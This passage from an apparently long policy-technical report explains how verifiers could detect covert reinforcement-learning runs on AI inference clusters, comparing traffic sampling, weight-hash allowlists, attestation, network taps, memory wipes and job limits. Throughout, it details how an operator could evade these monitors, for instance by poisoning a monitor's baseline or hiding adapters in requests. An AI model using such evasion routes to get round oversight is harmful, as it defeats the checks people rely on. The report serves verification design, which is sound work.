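2. The verifier picks several ten-minute periods at random, and the operator produces the traffic records for them. The operator has already handed over hashes of these records, so it can't rewrite them.
3. Inspectors trace where the generated text went and what the recipient did with it.
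4. The operator keeps the weights fixed for a week. Customers can still use the service, but a run with ten-minute steps would pass a lag of 256 steps after about 43 hours.

In Cankaya's system, an operator who can't produce a record that matches its hash fails the check, whatever the reason, so losing records doesn't help the operator. If repeating a computation gives a different result, the verifier investigates, because the cause may be a false declaration or a technical problem. Cankaya also wants an agreed limit on faults in the checking equipment, since a dishonest verifier could trigger them deliberately to extract information.

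### The cost of each error

Accusing a lawful operator can interrupt a service, expose customers' data and make other operators less willing to cooperate. It also makes the next accusation less credible. Missing a prohibited training run lets the developer finish the model, perhaps without outsiders learning that it exists.

The verifier should take a step when the probability of a violation exceeds this threshold:

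threshold = cost of a mistaken step ÷ (cost of a mistaken step + cost of not acting against a real run)

Suppose a missed run does 50 units of harm. A written question to a lawful operator does 1 unit, so the threshold probability for asking is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 per cent. A formal accusation against a lawful operator does 200 units, which puts the threshold for accusing at 80 per cent. The single alarm, at 38 per cent, justifies the question but not the accusation. The same is true of the 3 per cent alarm from the example in which only one allocation in 1,000 runs reinforcement learning.

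A test for frequent new versions mostly misses runs that refresh rarely, and an operator who knows the test can choose to refresh rarely. If all 20 operators in the example switched to daily refreshes and the test then caught only two of them, it would still raise 29 false alarms, and 6 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Lowering the threshold to catch the other 18 would also flag every product updated daily.

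No measurement can determine how many missed runs are acceptable. An article in War on the Rocks recalls the talks on a nuclear test ban, where the disputed numbers were based on each government's political judgement of how much uncertainty to accept, not on seismologists' findings. The talks produced no comprehensive ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Banning those would have required intrusive verification.

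### After a clean result

A monitor that raises few alarms may be broken. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5 per cent of a set of permitted-work recordings lay above it. Adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows in that set raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all of the best-hidden training. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so there was no sign of the fault. An operator who ran reinforcement learning while inspectors recorded the normal pattern of weight loads could corrupt that record in a similar way.

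The remedy is to test the monitor with known examples that resemble what an operator might hide. Kimpson's corrupted monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of openly run training, so it would have passed a test that used only such training. In the invented case, the operator could load a series of harmless 10 GB updates into one replica without telling the people reading the meters when. A full 1,000 GB load would be too easy to detect.

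Sampling can also miss new versions. If a share p of all periods contains a new version, the chance that n random checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, according to Cankaya's formula. A 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute periods. With 300 checks, the verifier has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one new version if the run refreshes its weights daily, but only a 19 per cent chance if it refreshes them three times a month.

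Even with complete and honest records, a clean result doesn't rule out a run that rarely refreshes the weights on the inference cluster, generates all its rollouts from a fixed model, or uses other chips. A clean result may also become less informative over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that classifiers can separate training from inference only while the two differ at the hardware level, and that this difference may shrink as their designs converge.

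## Confirming which weights are loaded

The signs discussed so far become weaker as a run refreshes its weights less often. The verifier can avoid this problem if the operator declares every version of the weights before loading it, and the verifier checks that no other version runs. A training run then shows up as undeclared versions, and one is enough to detect it, whether the run refreshes its weights every ten minutes or every ten days.

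*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes two such rules among its examples of what rival states might agree to. Developers would register a hash of every checkpoint during and after training, which fixes the checkpoint's content without revealing it. They would also need approval for each model before using it, even internally. Cankaya regards checking a model against an approved list as unambiguous, unlike judging the purpose of its output. The hard part is proving that the weights in the chips' memory are the ones on the list.

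### Checking hashes when a model loads

Changing a single bit of a file changes its hash, so an allowlist of hashes can distinguish versions that differ in one weight. The simplest check takes place as a machine loads the model:

1. The operator submits the hash of a new version, along with any training history the agreement requires.
2. The agreement's technical body approves the version and adds its hash to the allowlist.
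3. When a machine loads the files, its software computes their hash and looks for it on the list.
4. If the hash isn't there, the machine refuses to start.

*Caleta* (2026) describes a server for locally run models that makes a similar check. The server refuses to start if a file is missing or unreadable, or has the wrong size or hash. Its reports cover only file integrity, and its operating records are unsigned, so a verifier who distrusted the operator wouldn't accept them.

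A rollout worker with this check would refuse a full copy of an undeclared version. It might still accept a delta update, which can overwrite values in memory after the machine has started. An adapter would also get through if the list covered only the main weights. A stored KV cache from outside would get through too, and a trainer can adjust cached values much as it adjusts weights. An operator who controls the software can remove the check. On its own, an allowlist prevents mistakes more than evasion, but the other methods need it for comparison.

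### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation does the check in hardware that the operator is not supposed to be able to alter. The hardware measures what the machine has loaded and signs the result with a protected key.

*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) applies this to a company that serves a model from a cloud provider's machine. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, a part of the server that the hardware isolates from the rest. A customer or auditor can then check that the requested model wrote an answer, and not a smaller one. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes what the signatures can contain:

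1. The hardware signs a hash of the input, together with a number that it uses only once.
2. The model produces its output.
3. The hardware signs a combined hash that ties the output to that input and to the model's weights.
4. A regulator or other verifier checks the signature and recomputes the hashes.

Hardware attestations are expensive, so the system can cover a whole batch of queries with one.

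If a rollout worker received new weights, the signed hash would change, and the new hash would accompany every later rollout. The verifier wouldn't have to read any text or rely on a sample. However, the hardware would have to measure the weights again after each write to memory, and the hash would have to include adapters.

The method also depends entirely on trusting the hardware. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage* assumes that the platform's hardware and firmware work as intended, and it excludes physical attacks. But the operator of an inference allocation may have years of physical access to the machines and a government's help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates on-chip security features as the most transparent option, but warns of severe security problems, such as untrusted suppliers, and says insecure chips may need replacing.

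Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to chips that two rival states could both trust. *A system overview* cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the distribution of trace materials during manufacture, without adding or moving any component. It also notes that three decades of nuclear arms control research produced no mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips. Attestation is therefore better suited to a regulator checking a domestic company than to two rival states checking each other.

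### Recording all traffic and recomputing samples

Network taps avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust. A tap intercepts or copies the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world. Combined with the evaluation facility from *A system overview*, the procedure works like this:

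1. The tap computes a hash of each group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A passive optical splitter gives the operator the same signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else leaves.
2. The operator stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a record of what each stretch of it was and which version of the model produced it.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
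4. The operator feeds the matching traffic into a sealed facility inside the data centre. Substituted data would have the wrong hash.
5. At least three computer systems from different supply chains repeat the calculation with the declared weights. The operator, the verifier and a third party each trust one of them.
6. If the systems agree and the answer matches, the facility reports little more than which hashes it checked.

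New weights for a rollout worker would pass through the tap, so the operator would have to declare them in the manifest or lie about them. The operator could hide them in incoming requests, because Cankaya and colleagues set no limit on how much hidden information those requests can carry. Prompts, documents and images can contain almost anything, and a 160 MB adapter would fit into a few videos.

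The rollouts are harder to disguise. A trainer elsewhere needs their text, which also has to pass through the tap, and recomputation with the declared weights won't reproduce text from another version. Taps at the border are meant to stop the results of hidden computation from leaving, though they can't stop the computation directly. A rollout worker is useless to the trainer if its results can't get out.

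Sampling rollouts also works much better than sampling refreshes. In the worked case, 300 random checks had a 19 per cent chance of finding a new version if the run refreshed three times a month. But once the run has loaded its first undeclared version, every later rollout comes from an undeclared version. If such rollouts make up 1 per cent of all answers, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting a share of 0.1 per cent, however much traffic the data centre handles.

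An operator could try to bypass the taps by sending data over radio or power lines. According to *A system overview*, it is realistic to keep such channels below kilobits per second, but not at zero. At one kilobit per second, a 160 MB adapter would take 15 days to arrive, and a 10 GB delta update would take about two and a half years.

### How exact the recomputation has to be

Successive versions of a policy often produce the same next token, so a short answer may match even if the wrong version generated it. Longer rollouts make the versions easier to tell apart. If they differ at one token in a thousand, a 5,000-token rollout will match less than 1 per cent of the time. The operator has to fix the random numbers used to sample tokens in advance, or it could attribute any difference to chance.

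The verifier can also compare the model's intermediate results. *A system overview* suggests recording hashes of these results to distinguish slightly different computations that produce the same tokens. The hashes aren't enough alone, because an operator could generate a rollout with new weights, run the finished text through the declared weights, and record the hashes from that second pass. The recomputation also has to check the choice of tokens.

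Rounding makes internal numbers difficult to compare. A chip rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Many engineers regard the resulting variation as unavoidable noise. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that most of it is predictable. The June 2026 paper tested two widely used inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without modifying them. Repeated runs gave identical results, bit for bit, when these conditions stayed the same:

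- the model of chip
- the software versions
- the number format of the weights
- the way the chips divide the model
- the number of sequences in the batch

The content of the other sequences never affected the result, so the operator only has to record how many there were, which is one integer per forward pass. The exception was a software component for some compressed models that adds partial results in whatever order they become ready. Switching to another component solved the problem for the affected model.

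The verifier doesn't need the same chips as the cluster. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU, and validated it on a complete forward pass through a model with 4 billion weights. Earlier work made results independent of batch size but reduced throughput by about 20 per cent. Recording the batch size instead avoids that loss.

The main experiments vary the hardware, software, number format and batch size but not the version of the weights, so their relevance to reinforcement learning is an inference. The inference is fairly safe because a typical refresh changes about 1 per cent of the values, spread over nearly every part of the model, which makes a bit-for-bit match very unlikely. A looser test that allowed for rounding might accept the new version. Cankaya makes a related point that statistical checks on outputs can limit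 how much an operator hides in them but can't rule out hiding altogether.

Keeping the software reproducible could still be a burden. In the discussion of *A system overview*, one critic argued that every library and custom program would have to stay reproducible, and that any update could break this. Cankaya replied that the main inference programs are already deterministic. The critic conceded the point for inference, which is all that checking a rollout worker requires, but not for training.

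Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace the sealed facility. They let the operator prove, without showing anyone the weights, that a committed model produced an answer. Cankaya starts from a published system that needs 803 seconds of GPU time per proof for a model with 13 billion weights. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, the operator could use 100 for proofs and show each day, with 95 per cent confidence, that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules. But the proofs use whole numbers, and reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a proof is an unsolved problem.

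### Wiping memory and reloading approved copies

A verifier can also remove undeclared weights without finding them. The operator clears a machine's memory, proves that nothing remains and reloads an approved version. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a first test of the proof:

1. The verifier sends a starting number.
2. The machine computes a long series of values from it, each dependent on earlier ones, and fills its memory with a selection of them.
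3. The verifier asks for the values at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer.
4. A machine that has kept other data in that space has to recompute the missing value, which takes too long. In the test, the processor could do about 41,000 of the necessary calculations in a millisecond, and recomputing a value required at least 65,536.

The test used a server with Nvidia H200s. Scaled up to one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system, the results imply that wiping the working memory of the processors and GPUs would take about 43 minutes. The often-quoted figure of about 24 hours includes the drives and is also an extrapolation. Amodo Design filled a single one-terabyte drive in an hour and 35 minutes, during which the drive slowed from an advertised 4,000 MB/s to an average of about 160. A GB200 system with 15 TB of drives would take about 15 times as long, unless it can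 write to several drives in parallel. Both figures come from a corrected version of the post, because the original calculation omitted part of the security requirement.

A wipe leaves no evidence that a rollout worker had received new weights, but it forces the operator to send them again, which can take a long time if the link is slow. Suppose a policy has a trillion weights of two bytes each, and 5 per cent of them have drifted from the approved version. The update is then about 225 GB and takes 2.6 days to send at 1 MB/s. If the machines were wiped every day, the update would never arrive in full. A daily wipe lasting 43 minutes would take the machines out of service for 3 per cent of the time.

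This affects adapters much less. Resending a 160 MB adapter takes less than three minutes at the same speed, and the operator may not have to resend it at all, because it could survive in memory that the wipe can't reach. Amodo Design expects that memory, which includes the space for drivers, to be less than 1 GiB, but this could still hold six such adapters. The operator also has to wipe all connected machines at once, or it could move the weights from one to another. To stay available during a wipe, a service would therefore need several isolated groups of machines.

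### Limiting the size of each job

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* instead proposes checking that the work divides into separate jobs, each with limited input, output and computation. Inference naturally has this property, while large-scale training can't have it. The operator proves, without revealing confidential information, that the limits hold.

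A limit of 10 MB of input per job would allow ordinary prompts, since 250 tokens take up about a kilobyte, but it would block a 10 GB delta update, which is 1,000 times the limit, and a 160 MB adapter, which is 16 times the limit. Splitting the update into small pieces doesn't help if every answer has to follow from a fixed version of the weights plus the job's own input. A rollout from the new version depends on all the pieces, so they all count as its input.

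However, the limit has to suit the service. A model that accepts long videos may need hundreds of megabytes of input, which is enough to send an adapter. The limit would also allow rollouts from a fixed version, because these are small, separate jobs.

| Method | New full copy or delta update | New adapter | Rollouts from an approved, unchanged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash check at loading | Blocks a full copy, may miss a delta update | Blocks it only if the list covers adapters | Allows them |
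| Attestation | Hash changes, if the hardware measures again after each write | Hash changes only if it includes adapters | Hash stays the same |
| Taps and recomputation | Sampled rollouts don't match | Sampled rollouts don't match | Rollouts match |
| Memory wipe | Removes the update but leaves no record of it | May survive, and is quick to send again | No effect |
| Limits on each job | Input far too large | Input too large, unless the service accepts large files | Within the limits |

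### Simple limits or evidence of every workload

Researchers disagree about how much evidence a verifier should collect. Cankaya argues in *A system overview* that totals, such as the FLOP used in training or the share of computation spent on inference, reveal too little about compliance. Cankaya's proposed system instead records evidence that can identify every forward pass. The verifier can then check old records against new rules, and an operator has to anticipate methods of analysis that don't exist yet. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who tested traffic limits between machines, value simple limits because a byte counter reveals very little about models or customers.

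Reinforcement learning is a difficult case for the simpler approach of limiting communication. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that such limits might hardly slow it, since a developer could generate rollouts on the 95 per cent of its computing power that is under verification and keep the other 5 per cent hidden. Limits hinder large updates to large models, but an adapter is small enough to fit under any limit that leaves room for a busy service. A verifier who needs to know which version is running therefore needs evidence about individual answers. A byte limit is still useful alongside that evidence because it restricts what can arrive unnoticed between checks.

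That evidence puts secrets at risk. The sealed facility handles weights and customers' data on computers that the verifier has programmed, and Cankaya accepts practically no leakage from it. The operator also has to store the traffic, or be able to reproduce it, for as long as the verifier may ask for it. Storage is affordable, since Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a streaming service adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token, and at that rate the 41 million tokens in the earlier example of one trainer step would take about 8 GB. A long-lived archive of customers' conversations is the greater concern, because thieves or a government might want it. An allowlist reveals far less, mainly how often an operator changes its models.

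Cankaya's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to be deployed within weeks or months. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration tap to take a small engineering team a few months. Physical security adds to the cost, since people or sensors have to guard the cables, the facility and the perimeter.

None of this is ready for use between hostile states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects operators to be able to circumvent monitoring on and off the chip until research makes substantial progress. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already run, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that operates the models itself. A domestic regulator could start with allowlists and attestation now,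 but rival states would first need working taps and a facility whose security both sides had tested by trying to break in.

### Deciding what goes on the list

An allowlist also needs rules for adding versions. *A system overview* suggests that a model might have to pass standard tests before approval, but testing a model requires running it. The agreement therefore needs a provisional category for models under evaluation, with limits on how many chips they can use and how many answers they can generate. Without those limits, an operator could generate rollouts indefinitely and call them tests.

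A cap on new versions isn't enough by itself. An operator allowed to add one version a month could present intermediate versions from training as product releases. Training in four rounds from fixed versions needed only three weight refreshes, so 12 additions a year would cover four such runs. A two-week review of each version would add six weeks to a run but wouldn't stop it. Reviewers would have to examine where each version came from, so the list should record its training history along with the hash.

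Customers' adapters arrive too often for individual review. In the earlier example, 1,000 customers each retrain once a week, so if each review took an hour, the work would occupy 25 people full time. A host could instead register every adapter automatically, with its hash, its owner and the model it modifies, so that the verifier can count each customer's new versions. To detect an operator that has spread a run over many accounts, the sealed facility could compare the adapters and report only whether those from supposedly unrelated customers were nearly identical.

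Urgent fixes require an exception, since an operator who discovers a dangerous fault can't wait two weeks. Often the operator can fix the fault without new weights by returning to an earlier approved version, changing the model's instructions or blocking certain requests. Otherwise, the agreement could let the operator register a new version and load it immediately, then remove it if it fails review. The number of these fixes needs its own limit, because two per quarter would give a dishonest operator eight more versions a year. Limiting their size wouldn't help much, since a small correction and a trainer step can change a similar share of the weights.

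An allowlist cannot exclude rollouts from an approved, unchanged model, because every check on the weights would correctly find a permitted version. The agreement would have to prohibit using the model this way. Cankaya treats forbidden uses of approved models as the hardest violation to detect, and proposes "inspector agents", AI models that read the sampled records inside the sealed facility. One commenter on *A system overview* expects them to raise so many false alarms that a cheating operator could persuade verifiers to ignore them. An inspector agent might notice 16 answers to the same problem going to one recipient, but not what the recipient did with them. A ban on sending such text to unmonitored chips would be easier to check, though it would also affect companies that generate synthetic data for lawful purposes.
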